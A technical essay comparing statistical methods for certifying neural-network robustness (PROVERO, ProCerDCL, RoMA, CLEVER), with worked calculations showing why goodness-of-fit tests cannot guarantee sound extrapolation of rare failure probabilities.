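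A second kind of confidence sequence treats the draws as a betting game. For each candidate value of p, a gambler starts with one coin and, before every draw, divides all the money between "failure" and "no failure". Money on the correct outcome is multiplied by 1/p if the draw is a failure and by 1/(1 − p) if it isn't. If the candidate is the true value, the gambler can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α coins is at most α. Once the money reaches that amount, the tester can exclude the candidate for good.

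After K failures in t draws, the gambler stakes a share of (K + ½)/(t + 1) on failure, which is close to the share of failures so far. This strategy doesn't depend on the candidate value, so a single run of draws can test every candidate, and the values that aren't rejected form an interval.

Suppose the candidate is p = 1% and no draw ever fails. The gambler first splits the money evenly between "failure" and "no failure" and loses almost half of it. After that, the gambler puts more and more on "no failure", and each clean draw eventually brings a gain of nearly 1%. The money reaches 100 coins, which is 1/α for α = 1%, after 851 draws. A tester who had planned a single check could have issued the certificate after 459, so being able to stop at any time nearly doubles the number of draws needed in this case. Splitting α equally over many checks can take even more: with 22,105 planned checks,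 one after every draw, and half of each share reserved for the lower limit, Clopper–Pearson would need 1,523 clean draws.

Voráček compared these methods on deciding whether a CIFAR-10 image is certifiable at a given radius. Across twelve settings, the betting method needed between 15% and 73% fewer draws on average than the schedule of Horváth and colleagues. In one setting with a radius of 0.5, the average fell from 1,976 draws to 531. The reductions in computing time were less consistent, and in two settings the reported time was longer.

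The same paper improves the Clopper–Pearson interval for a single check. It adds a random number W between 0 and 1 to the calculation, which smooths the jumps between neighbouring counts and makes the coverage exactly 1 − α. No other interval with the same coverage excludes false values more often. The gain is greatest for nearly unanimous votes. After 100,000 unanimous votes, W = 0.5 would raise the certified radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

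This trade-off seems questionable for a safety certificate. Two testers with identical votes could report different radii, and when W is below 0.001 the formula sets no upper limit on the radius. The guarantee allows this because it happens no more often than the error budget permits, but a user would be right to ignore such a certificate.

### From PROVERO to ProCerDCL

The methods of Baluta and colleagues and of Li and colleagues apply these ideas to the network itself and not to a smoothed version. PROVERO, the older of the two, saves draws by asking easier questions first. Its building block is a test that separates p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂. It makes a fixed number of draws and compares the share of failures with a single cut-off between the two values. The number of draws is

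N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/α′)

where α′ is the test's share of the error budget. Because N shrinks with the square of the gap between θ₁ and θ₂, a test with a wide gap needs very few draws.

PROVERO starts with the widest possible gaps, from 0 to θ on the left and from θ + η to 1 on the right. The left test can end the procedure only with a positive verdict, and the right test only with a negative one. If neither ends it, PROVERO halves both gaps, keeping the ends nearest the threshold fixed, and tests again. Once the gaps have shrunk to the margin η, a final test between θ and θ + η must return a verdict.

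This works well when p is far from the threshold. With θ = 10%, η = 0.1% and p = 30%, Baluta and colleagues need 4,246 draws for a negative verdict, whereas they calculate that estimating p directly with the required precision would take more than 55 million. Near the threshold, the early tests increase the number of draws needed, because each uses up part of the error budget. With θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and α = 1%, the final test takes about 34,000 draws, compared with 22,105 if the whole budget were reserved for it.

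The paper reports that PROVERO returned "None" for fewer than 5% of inputs in one benchmark and fewer than 2% in the other. This is puzzling because the published algorithm can't refuse. The experiments' time limits might explain the "None" results, but the paper describes these results only as inconclusive.

ProCerDCL does away with the intermediate tests. It keeps one running count of failures, computes limits L and U that remain valid under repeated checking, and applies three rules:

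- If U is at most θ, it issues a positive verdict.
- If L is above θ + η, it issues a negative verdict.
- If neither has happened when the draws reach a cap, it refuses.

The cap is PROVERO's formula for N with θ₁ = θ, θ₂ = θ + η and the full error budget, which gives 22,105 draws in the last example. This number of draws guarantees an answer within the error limits in PROVERO, but ProCerDCL uses it only to limit sampling. A lower cap in ProCerDCL would lead to more refusals but no more errors.

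Li and colleagues compute L and U with either Clopper–Pearson, splitting the budget equally among all planned checks, or a confidence sequence that is mathematically the same as Voráček's betting method. With Clopper–Pearson, a network that reaches the cap gets a positive verdict only if fewer than about 0.7% of the draws have failed, and a negative one only if more than about 1.9% have. The method therefore abstains over a considerably wider range than the band from 1% to 1.5% in which neither verdict would be true.

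This caution also makes errors much rarer than the error budget allows. Li and colleagues ran simulations with known violation probabilities and an error budget of 1%. They found no false verdicts in the 10,000 runs where the probability was outside the band, and a single false verdict in the 2,000 runs where it was inside the band or at its upper edge.

Their largest set of checks concerns compilers, the programs that translate a network into faster code for particular hardware. Compilation changes how the computer rounds numbers, which occasionally changes the network's label for an input. A violation here is a perturbed input that the original and compiled networks label differently, so the results measure agreement between the two versions, not robustness. With θ = 0.001, ProCerDCL issued 817 positive verdicts, 4 negative verdicts and 19 refusals in 840 checks, an answer rate of nearly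 98%. The median check took 13,312 draws, and each draw required running both networks.

The refusals and negative verdicts came mostly from networks whose violation probability was close to the threshold. Another experiment shows this more clearly. Li and colleagues altered the weights in one layer of a compiled network and checked it around 30 inputs, again with θ = 0.001. The middle column gives the violation probability measured over all 30 inputs, counting only draws on which the original network kept its label.

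| Size of the alteration | Violation probability | Positive / refused / negative |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.025% | 30 / 0 / 0 |
| 2% | 0.038% | 26 / 4 / 0 |
| 5% | 0.059% | 19 / 11 / 0 |
| 10% | 0.10% | 12 / 11 / 7 |
| 20% | 0.21% | 9 / 5 / 16 |
| 120% | 3.8% | 7 / 0 / 23 |

Refusals are most common around the threshold and disappear again when the fault is large. Seven inputs in the last row still received positive verdicts because the violation probability varies between inputs. An ordinary test on 1,000 unperturbed images would have given little warning, since the 20% alteration changed the answer for only one of them.

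To compare ProCerDCL with PROVERO, Li and colleagues searched for the largest perturbation size at which a compiled network could be certified as robust, using 50 inputs in each of four settings. PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws per search as ProCerDCL. On a small classifier for handwritten digits, for example, PROVERO averaged 375,000 draws and ProCerDCL with the confidence sequence averaged 90,700.

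Part of that saving comes from ProCerDCL being allowed to refuse. A search moves towards the size at which p reaches the threshold, so it inevitably includes hard checks. Refused checks used 61% of ProCerDCL's draws, and 43% of its searches ended with a refusal inside the band, where PROVERO would have had to answer.

Users can reduce the number of draws by widening the margin η or accepting lower confidence (a larger α). In one setting, doubling η cut the number of draws by 58%, and halving it multiplied them by 2.8. Reducing α from 1% to 0.1% required only 36% more draws. This suggests that a user with a limited number of draws should widen the margin before lowering the confidence, at least if negative verdicts matter less than positive ones.

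Li and colleagues also built "forced-decision" versions of ProCerDCL, which never refuse. These versions reserve part of the error budget for a final test at the cap, which must return either a positive or a negative verdict. They take about 20% to 30% more draws than the corresponding versions that may refuse. PROVERO still needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many draws as the forced-decision versions, and this comparison is fairer because PROVERO also always answers.

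The forced variants give up the guarantee inside the band, where they may issue false positive verdicts as freely as PROVERO. Their certified perturbation sizes were 5% to 8% larger than when refusal was allowed, and between 94% and 100% of the searches ended on a check that the paper places inside the band. The sizes are larger because the forced variants certify some perturbation sizes at which the violation probability may already exceed what the user accepts, not because the test is more powerful.

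## How does a goodness-of-fit test decide whether a verdict is issued?

A counting method needs more draws to certify a lower failure probability. Levy and Katz cite federal guidance that an extremely improbable aircraft failure should have a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. To certify a violation probability p that low with an error budget α of 1%, a counting method would need about 4.6 billion draws without a failure. The computer in one of Levy and Katz's experiments processed about 4,500 perturbed images per second. At that speed, certifying a single photograph would take about twelve days.

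RoMA usually makes only 1,000 draws because it fits a normal curve to the wrong labels' scores, which reflect how close each perturbed input came to failing as well as whether it failed. Suppose these scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above τ = 0.6 counts as a failure. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the mean, and only about one in a billion values from a normal distribution would exceed it.

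The highest of 1,000 such scores would typically be about 0.46, so the estimate concerns scores far above those in the sample. It depends on the assumption that the scores follow the curve that far. RoMA therefore uses a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether a sample is compatible with an assumed curve, to decide whether to issue an estimate.

Levy and Katz present this check as an improvement on methods that assume scores are normally distributed. They mistakenly include the smoothing procedure of Cohen and colleagues among these methods, but that procedure adds normally distributed noise without assuming that the scores are normal.

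### RoMA step by step

The user supplies a network, an input, a perturbation size ε, a confidence threshold τ, a number of draws n and a distribution of perturbations, which is normally uniform. RoMA then does the following:

1. Draw n perturbed copies of the input, each within ε of the original.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest score of any wrong label.
3. Apply the Anderson–Darling test to the recorded scores. If they pass, go to step 6.
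4. Rescale the scores with the Box–Cox transformation and test them again.
5. If they fail again, return "Fail" and stop.
6. Compute the mean m and the standard deviation s of the scores, using the rescaled ones if step 4 was necessary.
7. Compute z = (τ − m)/s and return Φ(z), the share of a normal distribution that lies below this point.

The returned number estimates 1 − p, the probability that a random perturbation does not make the network fail. To get a verdict, the user has to compare this estimate with θ.

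In step 7, τ must be on the same scale as the scores. The published pseudocode rescales τ in every case, which would be wrong for scores that passed the first test. Levy and Katz's worked example correctly leaves τ unchanged for such scores.

Step 2 also requires τ to be at least 0.5, a condition that the paper doesn't mention. Levy and Katz treat an input as a failure exactly when the highest wrong score exceeds τ. The scores sum to one, so a wrong label that scores above 0.5 must rank first. With τ = 0.4, however, a wrong label could score 0.45 and still rank below the correct label at 0.5, and RoMA would count a correct answer as a failure. The paper's experiments avoid this problem because they use τ = 0.6.

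### The Anderson–Darling test

The test compares two cumulative curves. F(x) is the share of the fitted normal distribution that lies below x, and Fₙ(x) is the share of the n sampled scores at or below x. The test statistic is a weighted total of the squared gaps between them:

A² = n · ∫ (Fₙ(x) − F(x))² / (F(x) · (1 − F(x))) dF(x)

The denominator gives more weight to the tails. It equals 0.25 at the median but only about 0.01 at the 99th percentile, so the same squared gap counts about 25 times as much there. This compensates for chance producing smaller gaps in the tails than in the middle. The weighting suits RoMA, which takes its answer from the upper tail.

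If x₁ is the lowest score and xₙ the highest, a program can compute the statistic without an integral:

A² = −n − (1/n) · Σ (2i − 1) · [ln F(xᵢ) + ln(1 − F(xₙ₊₁₋ᵢ))], where the sum runs over i = 1, …, n

A larger A² means a worse fit. Its p-value is the probability that a truly normal sample would fit at least as badly. RoMA accepts the scores only if this p-value is above 0.15, which for large samples means an A² below about 0.56. Levy and Katz call the cut-off α, but it is unrelated to the error budget.

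An exact test with this cut-off rejects 15% of truly normal samples, three times as many as with the more common 0.05. The high cut-off is the more cautious choice here, because a rejection only leaves the user without an answer, while after a pass RoMA relies on the normal curve. In most research a low cut-off is more cautious, because researchers want to avoid announcing an effect that isn't there. Levy and Katz write that the high cut-off guarantees "that no major deviation from normality was found", which is weaker than guaranteeing that none exists.

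### The Box–Cox transformation

If the scores fail the first test, RoMA replaces each score x with

BC(x) = (x^λ − 1)/λ if λ ≠ 0, and BC(x) = ln(x) if λ = 0

With λ = 1, the transformation subtracts 1 from every score. A smaller λ compresses the high scores relative to the low ones, which shortens a long upper tail, and a λ above 1 does the opposite. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so a score exceeds τ exactly when the transformed score exceeds the transformed τ. The probability of a failure is therefore the same on both scales.

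Levy and Katz choose λ with SciPy, a standard Python library, which searches for the value at which a normal curve best explains the data. With only one adjustable number, the transformation can make a lopsided histogram more symmetric but cannot merge two well-separated peaks. The second test is also easier to pass than its cut-off suggests, because SciPy has already chosen λ to make these scores look normal.

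### Two worked examples

Levy and Katz illustrate the algorithm with VGG16, an image classifier, and 10,000 perturbed copies of each of two photographs. The scores for the first photograph passed the test without rescaling. Their mean was 0.499 and their standard deviation 0.059, so with τ = 0.6:

z = (0.6 − 0.499)/0.059 = 1.712

Φ(1.712) = 95.65%

The estimated violation probability is therefore 4.35%. The paper reports 1.741 and 95.91%. The difference is small, but slightly too large to be explained by rounding of the mean and standard deviation.

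A curve is hardly necessary in this example. If p is 4.35%, about 435 of the 10,000 copies should fail, and counting the failures would give p to within about 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, with no assumption about the scores.

The scores for the second photograph failed the first test and passed after a transformation with λ = 0.534. The rescaled scores had a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092:

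BC(0.6) = (0.6^0.534 − 1)/0.534 = −0.447

z = (−0.447 + 0.79)/0.092 = 3.73

Φ(3.73) = 99.99%

Levy and Katz report 3.71 and 99.98%, although 3.71 also gives 99.99%. Their percentage implies a failure probability of 0.02%, which is twice the 0.01% implied by 99.99%.

The unrounded estimate of p is 0.0097%, so only about one of the 10,000 copies should fail. After a single failure, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval at α = 1% extends to 0.066%. If the rescaled scores are normal, the fitted curve gives a much narrower range, putting p between roughly 0.008% and 0.012% with 95% confidence, ignoring any error in λ.

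The second example also shows why the first test matters. If the rescaled scores are normal, the original ones have a mean of about 0.36, a standard deviation of about 0.057 and a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. A method that assumed normality without testing for it would fit a normal curve directly to the original scores, which would place τ 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. It would then estimate a failure probability of about one in 70,000, roughly a seventh of the one in 10,300 estimated from the rescaled scores.

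### How often RoMA gives an answer

Levy and Katz ran RoMA on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) later applied it to two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, which they used to classify sentences as positive or negative. They generated up to 1,000 variants of each sentence by replacing words with others of similar meaning.

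| Network | Queries | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10,000 images, before Box–Cox | 12.82% |
| VGG16 | 10,000 images at a range of perturbation sizes | 82% |
| VGG16 | 10,000 images at ε = 0.04 | 90.48% |
| BERT, best checkpoint | 1,821 sentences | 81.60% |
| BERT, final checkpoint | 1,821 sentences | 75.07% |

In the first row, 1,282 of the 10,000 images passed. An exact test would pass 85% of truly normal samples, which suggests that at most about 1,500 images had normal scores before transformation. Most of RoMA's answers depend on the Box–Cox transformation.

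The BERT figures may not be comparable with the others, because Levy and colleagues do not state whether the figures include sentences that passed only after the transformation. They also describe the recorded score as the second-highest, which is the highest score for a wrong label only when the network answers correctly. With two labels, the second-highest score cannot exceed 0.5, the threshold in this experiment, so the description, taken literally, would rule out any failures. Presumably they recorded the wrong label's score, as in the original algorithm.

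The answer rate of 90.48% comes from an experiment that compared categories. The average failure probability was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. These averages cover only the images that passed the test, because the others received no score. They also cast some doubt on Levy and Katz's argument that failures are too rare to count. In 1,000 draws, they correspond to 29 failures per cat image and 6 per truck image, although many images will have had far fewer.

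In another experiment, Levy and colleagues imitated typing errors by replacing single characters. They sampled 500 sentences with 500 variants each, and the scores failed the test even after the Box–Cox transformation. RoMA's algorithm returns "Fail" in this case, but they still reported average robustness scores for both models and warned that the results were not guaranteed to carry over to other inputs. There were few enough possible typos for them to check the averages by trying every one, but RoMA's users will rarely have that option.

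They don't explain why the typo scores were so far from normal. Perhaps a wrong letter in "terrible" hides the word that decides the sentiment, whereas a wrong letter in "the" changes little. The scores would then form separate clusters, which a power function can't merge.

### Refusals at small and large perturbation sizes

RoMA refused more often at small and large values of ε than at values in between. Levy and Katz speculate that the transformation cannot produce a normal distribution at either extreme because the scores are close to uniform. When ε is small, they suggest, the copies are almost identical and receive almost identical scores, spread nearly uniformly over a narrow range. When ε is large, they suggest, the copies cover so much of the input space that every label comes up about equally often, and the scores are again close to uniform.

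The explanation for small ε is doubtful. The Anderson–Darling test fits the normal curve to the sample's own mean and standard deviation, so a narrow spread alone can't make the scores fail. A network's output also responds almost linearly to very small perturbations. For a CIFAR-10 image, each score is roughly a constant plus a weighted sum of 3,072 independent pixel changes, and such sums tend to be close to normal unless a few pixels dominate. The scores should therefore become more normal as ε shrinks. Rounding might cause the refusals, since scores that differ only in their last digits are stored as just a few distinct values.

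Levy and Katz conclude that mid-range perturbation sizes are more relevant. But a user should choose ε according to the disturbances the system may face, and these may fall outside the range where the test tends to pass.

They also suggest that a larger sample can sometimes turn a refusal into an answer. This can happen when the scores are normal but failed the test by chance. If the scores are not normal, a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect it, so refusals should become more common.

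### Tests that do not block the answer

Other researchers use goodness-of-fit tests to support an assumption in general, without making each answer depend on the test result. An early example is CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. CLEVER estimates a distance within which no perturbation can change the network's label, rather than estimating a violation probability.

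The method divides the lead of the network's answer over another label by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink near the input. If the lead is 2 and falls by at most 4 per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the answer to that label. The network's output gives the lead, but the fastest rate is hard to find, and random sampling will usually miss it.

CLEVER therefore samples 500 batches of 1,024 points and keeps the steepest slope in each batch. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of such maxima can approach only one of three families of curves as the batches grow. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper end a:

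P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a

CLEVER fits *a*, *b* and *c* to the 500 maxima and uses *a* as its estimate of the steepest slope. Like RoMA, it uses a fitted curve to infer something the sample probably doesn't contain.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the sample's cumulative curve and the fitted one, with no extra weight for the tails. With a cut-off of 0.05, between 93.3% and 100% of the fits passed, depending on the network, target label and distance measure. In most groups, all or nearly all passed.

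These results are suspiciously good, because an exact test would reject 5% of samples even if every one came from a reverse Weibull distribution. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes a curve fixed in advance. A curve fitted to the sample being tested lies closer to that sample, which is probably why the test rejects too rarely. The usual cut-offs for the Anderson–Darling test of normality allow for this effect.

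CLEVER returns a score whether or not an individual fit passes. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, every fit passed. Yet for up to a quarter of the examples, attacks found an adversarial input closer than the distance CLEVER had estimated to be safe, though usually only slightly closer.

The error can be much larger for networks whose slopes give little indication of how the output changes, which Goodfellow (2018) examined in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. In the extreme case of a staircase, almost every sampled point lies on a flat step, so the estimated slope is close to zero and the estimated safe distance is enormous, even if the next step changes the label. Goodfellow's general objection is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and testing the sampled slopes can't reveal jumps that the sampling missed.

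*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) addresses one source of the problem. Some networks process their input with a step that has no usable slope, so the extended method replaces that step with a smooth approximation when it computes slopes.

Researchers have also tested distributions across images instead of across perturbations. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger et al., 2025) used formal verifiers to find, for each image, the largest perturbation size at which a network provably keeps its answer. It then tested whether these sizes are log-normally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. For 11 of 12 conventionally trained classifiers of handwritten digits, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 0.05 level did not reject this hypothesis. If the pattern were general, a modest number of images would be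 enough to predict a network's robustness on the rest.

The pattern doesn't seem to be general. Bosman and colleagues also examined networks trained adversarially, meaning on perturbed inputs designed to mislead them. On test images, 9 of 20 such networks failed the goodness-of-fit test and 8 passed. The test was invalid for the other 3 because some images had a largest safe size of zero, which a log-normal distribution doesn't allow.

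Even the eight passes are weak evidence. In four of them, the verifier had found no value for about half of the images, so the test had little data for detecting a poor fit. Conventional training is also not enough to produce a log-normal distribution. Only 3 of the 11 conventionally trained networks passed in the same comparison, which included more complex designs and harder images than the original 12.

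Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, measured how much the log-normal assumption reduces the amount of data needed. They estimated the perturbation size that a network can withstand on 95% of images. To tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, they needed about 100 images with the assumption and at least 200 without it. They did not make their estimates conditional on a goodness-of-fit test, and one of their three networks was the digit classifier that had failed Bosman and colleagues' test. Even for that network, the assumption did no visible harm, since the resulting intervals overlapped the reference estimate from 850 images.

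Halving the data is a small gain compared with what RoMA gets from its normal curve. Among 100 images, about five should fall below the size that Kielhöfer and colleagues wanted to estimate, so their data constrain the curve at that size. RoMA often evaluates its curve at scores higher than any in the sample, so no data show whether the curve still fits there.

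## Can a certificate be false after the test has passed?

Passing the Anderson–Darling test doesn't guarantee that RoMA's result is sound. Levy and Katz argue that the test ensures RoMA doesn't treat a non-normal distribution as normal, and that this "guarantees the soundness" of the scores it returns. Neither claim holds, because scores that depart from the normal curve where it matters most can pass the test, and even perfectly normal scores can lead to an estimate that is too favourable.

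### What a pass leaves open

RoMA's cut-off of 0.15 limits how often the test rejects normally distributed scores, but not how often it passes scores that aren't normal. The test's power, the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis, depends on the number of draws and on how the true distribution differs from a normal one. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2019), in *Should we test the model assumptions before running a model-based test?*, stress that a pass doesn't show the assumption to be true. At best, it rules out the kinds of departure that the test would very probably have detected.

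Normality tests have the least power on small samples. *Normality Testing with Neural Networks* (Simić, 2020) cites eleven simulation studies in which the tests often missed non-normal distributions when the sample had fewer than 100 values. RoMA usually draws 1,000, but it needs the normal curve to be accurate much further into the tail than most users of these tests do.

In the earlier example with a mean of 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.05 and τ = 0.6, a normal curve puts about one score in a billion above τ. Suppose the scores instead follow Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails. This distribution puts one score in 2.6 million above τ, so RoMA's estimate of p would typically be about 400 times too low. The two cumulative curves differ by at most about half a percentage point. In a sample of 1,000, this difference adds only about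 0.09 to the test statistic A². The cut-off is about 0.56, so most such samples pass.

The Anderson–Darling test gives extra weight to the tails, but this helps little because the test can only compare the fitted curve with scores that RoMA has drawn. Above the highest score, Fₙ equals 1 and the integrand shrinks to (1 − F)/F. If the highest of 1,000 scores lies at the 99.9th percentile of the fitted curve, the region above that score contributes about 0.0005 to A². RoMA takes its answer from this region whenever no sampled score reaches τ.

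### More draws, more refusals

A given departure from normality raises A² by an amount proportional to the number of draws. For the t distribution, the increase is about 0.009 with 100 draws, 0.09 with 1,000 and 0.9 with 10,000. The same network would therefore usually pass with 1,000 draws and usually fail with 10,000.

No network's scores are exactly normal, because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, whereas the scores lie between 0 and 1. The Box–Cox transformation doesn't remove the upper limit. It turns a score of 1 into 0 whatever the value of λ, so no rescaled score can exceed 0. This departure from normality is usually harmless. In Levy and Katz's second worked example, 0 lies 8.6 standard deviations above the mean of the rescaled scores, so no realistic sample would reveal the limit. But a network's scores will have other irregularities, and a large enough sample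 will expose them, so whether the scores pass the test depends partly on the sample size.

After a refusal, a smaller sample is therefore usually more likely to produce an answer than the larger one Levy and Katz suggest. This gives a tester who uses RoMA and wants a high answer rate a reason to collect less evidence. With a counting method, by contrast, more draws make a certificate more likely as long as p is below θ. The sample sizes Levy and Katz mention range from "a few hundred" to 10,000, and the same network could have quite different answer rates at the two extremes.

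Large samples also lead to refusals over departures from normality that hardly affect the estimate. Levy and Perl note that RoMA's averages for typing errors were close to the exact ones even though the scores had failed the normality test. Shamsudheen and Hennig point out that most tests of assumptions check only whether a violation exists, while users need to know whether it would damage their conclusion. RoMA's conclusion depends on the share of scores above τ, which a normality test doesn't measure.

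### Failures that the sample misses

The t distribution is smooth, but a network can also have a small group of failing inputs whose scores lie far from all the others. For example, 9,999 of every 10,000 perturbed inputs might give the normal scores described above, while the remaining one gives a wrong label a score of 0.9. This can happen naturally in text, where a single typo can turn "not" into "now".

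The probability that 1,000 draws include none of the failing inputs is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In that case, the sample comes from a normal distribution and passes the test at least 85% of the time. So RoMA has at least a 77% chance of returning a failure probability near one in a billion for a network that fails one time in 10,000.

If the sample includes a failing input, its score lies 12 standard deviations above the mean. It widens the fitted curve by about 7%, which adds about 1.3 to A² and makes the scores fail the test. Rescaling probably can't make them pass, so RoMA refuses to certify. The refusal is correct, but simply counting the failing inputs in the sample would also have revealed the failure. The test gives no warning in the 90% of cases where the sample contains no failing input.

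The general formula for missing a share q of failing inputs in n draws is (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Share of failing inputs | Chance that 1,000 draws miss them all | Chance that 10,000 draws miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.046% | 63% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.46% | 1% | under 0.01% |

This leads to a limit on every method that relies only on n independent draws, however cleverly it analyses the scores. Take a network that never fails, and let c be the probability that the method certifies it at threshold θ. Then replace a share q of its inputs, just above θ, with failing ones. With probability (1 − q)ⁿ, the draws include none of the replaced inputs, and the sample looks exactly like one from the safe network. The method therefore issues a false certificate with probability at least c(1 − q)ⁿ. To be sound, it must keep this at or below the error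 budget α for every q above θ, which requires

θ ≥ 1 − (α/c)^(1/n)

If a method always certifies the safe network (c = 1) and α = 1%, the smallest θ it can certify is 0.46% with 1,000 draws and 0.046% with 10,000. These are also the Clopper–Pearson upper limits after a run without failures, so in that case no method can do better than counting failures unless the tester makes assumptions about the scores.

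Refusing some safe networks barely changes the limit. If a gatekeeper test rejects 15% of them, c is 0.85 and the smallest θ at 1,000 draws falls from 0.46% to 0.44%. A method that rejected 90% of them could reach 0.23%.

For Levy and Katz's second photograph, RoMA reports a failure probability of 0.02%, or 0.01% going by the z-score. Either figure is less than half the assumption-free limit at 10,000 draws. Certifying 0.02% by counting would take about 23,000 draws without a failure. In the experiments with 1,000 draws, any certificate below 0.46% would depend on the normal curve.

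### What would justify the extrapolation

The missing assumption is that the scores, after any rescaling, follow the normal curve up to τ, or at least don't exceed τ more often than the curve predicts. This excludes both the heavier tail and the hidden group of failures. The assumption has to be justified by knowledge of the network, because the sample contains too little information about the tail.

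A weaker assumption, log-concavity, would also allow some extrapolation. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upwards, so it has only one peak and its tails fall at least exponentially. If the level rises in equal steps, the share of scores above it must shrink at each step by at least the same factor as at the step before. In the example, 50% of the scores lie above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.4, a factor of 22. Under this assumption, the next two steps of 0.1 must each shrink the share by at least that factor, so at most 0.0047% of the scores lie above 0.6.

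This is about one in 21,000, which is far higher than one in a billion but roughly a hundred times lower than the assumption-free limit at 1,000 draws. The calculation treats the two shares as known, so a real certificate would also have to allow for sampling error.

Another of the few properties that could exclude a hidden group of failures is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how much the score can change for a given change in the input. Levy and Katz, however, present it as an advantage that RoMA doesn't require such a limit.

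McDiarmid's inequality shows how strict the limit would have to be. Suppose that changing any one of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, within its allowed range, can never move the highest wrong score by more than c. If the pixel changes are independent and the scores have a true mean m below τ, then

P(score > τ) ≤ exp(−2(τ − m)²/(3,072c²))

With m = 0.3, τ = 0.6 and c = 0.0016, this is below one in a billion. With c = 0.0032, it is 0.33%, hardly better than counting 1,000 clean draws. The limit must also hold for every image within the perturbation size ε. Proving that normally requires the network's weights, and RoMA's main attraction is that it works without them.

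### An estimate without an interval

The second step of Levy and Katz's argument fails even if the scores are normally distributed. RoMA estimates the mean m and standard deviation s from a sample, so both contain random error, but it returns a single number with no confidence interval.

Suppose a user issues a positive verdict whenever RoMA's estimate of p is at or below θ. If a network's true p is just above θ, the estimate will still be at or below θ about half the time, so the probability of a false verdict is around 50%, while a typical error budget allows 1%.

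It isn't hard to calculate an interval. For a normal sample, the standard error of m is s/√n and that of s is about s/√(2n), and the two errors are independent. The standard error of z = (τ − m)/s is therefore approximately

√((1 + z²/2)/n)

The reported z of 3.71 corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.010%. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of z is 0.089, so the one-sided 95% lower limit, 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, is z = 3.56. This corresponds to a failure probability of 0.018%. Sampling error alone nearly doubles the failure probability the user should allow for.

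This still treats the exponent λ of the Box–Cox transformation as known. RoMA estimates λ from the same sample, and a small error in λ bends the curve most at its far end. When the scores' standard deviation is small compared with their mean, fitting λ raises the standard error of z to approximately

√((1 + z²/2 + (z² − 1)²/6)/n)

At z = 3.71, the last term is more than three times as large as the other two together. The table gives one-sided 95% upper limits for the failure probability.

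| Draws | RoMA's estimate | Upper limit if λ is known | Upper limit if RoMA fits λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.010% | 0.018% | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.012% | 0.015% |

The uncertainty grows quickly with z. At z = 6 and 1,000 draws, the same calculation raises an estimate of one in a billion about fourfold if λ is known and about ninetyfold if it isn't.

Levy and Perl nevertheless propose RoMA and its extension gRoMA as tools that compute a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on a system's failure rate. gRoMA averages RoMA's scores over a random selection of images from one category and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far this average may be from the average over the whole category. The inequality accounts for the random choice of images but not for errors in the individual scores. If RoMA underestimates the failure probability for most images, gRoMA's average will converge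 on a value that is also too low as the tester adds images.

### Fitting and testing on the same data

RoMA fits and tests the curve on the same sample. The Anderson–Darling cut-off of 0.56 accounts for the mean and standard deviation being estimated from that sample. The cut-off would be 1.61 if the curve were fixed in advance.

The cut-off doesn't account for the fitting of λ, which removes most of the sample's skewness before the second test. Applying the cut-off to the rescaled scores therefore rejects fewer than 15% of samples that a power function can make normal, and it also reduces the power against other distributions. *Box–Cox transformations in linear models* (Chen, Lockhart and Stephens, 2002) presents large-sample theory and tests of normality for data transformed this way. Levy and Katz don't mention any such adjustment.

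Scores that fail the first test are rescaled and tested again, so the overall procedure is more lenient than a cut-off of 0.15 suggests. Fitting λ on one set of draws and testing on another would remove the advantage of using the same scores for both, but it would still provide no information about scores above the highest one drawn.

### What statisticians found about testing first

Statisticians have long studied the effects of testing an assumption and then choosing a method according to the result. Shamsudheen and Hennig reviewed the literature and found that most of it is critical of this practice.

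One objection is that the test changes the data to which the main method applies. Even when the assumption is true, some samples fail the test by chance. The samples that pass are therefore not an ordinary selection from the original distribution, so the assumption doesn't strictly hold for them. Shamsudheen and Hennig call this the misspecification paradox. The philosopher and econometrician Aris Spanos dismisses the problem because he thinks the two tests address different questions about the data. Shamsudheen and Hennig argue instead that researchers should evaluate the whole procedure as they actually use it.

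The paradox does no harm in RoMA's first test if the scores are normal. A² depends only on the standardised scores (x − m)/s, which in a normal sample are statistically independent of m and s. RoMA computes its estimate from m and s alone, so passing the test gives no information about whether m and s are too high or too low. This independence disappears when the scores aren't normal. In the example with the hidden failures, nearly all the samples that pass are ones that missed the failing inputs.

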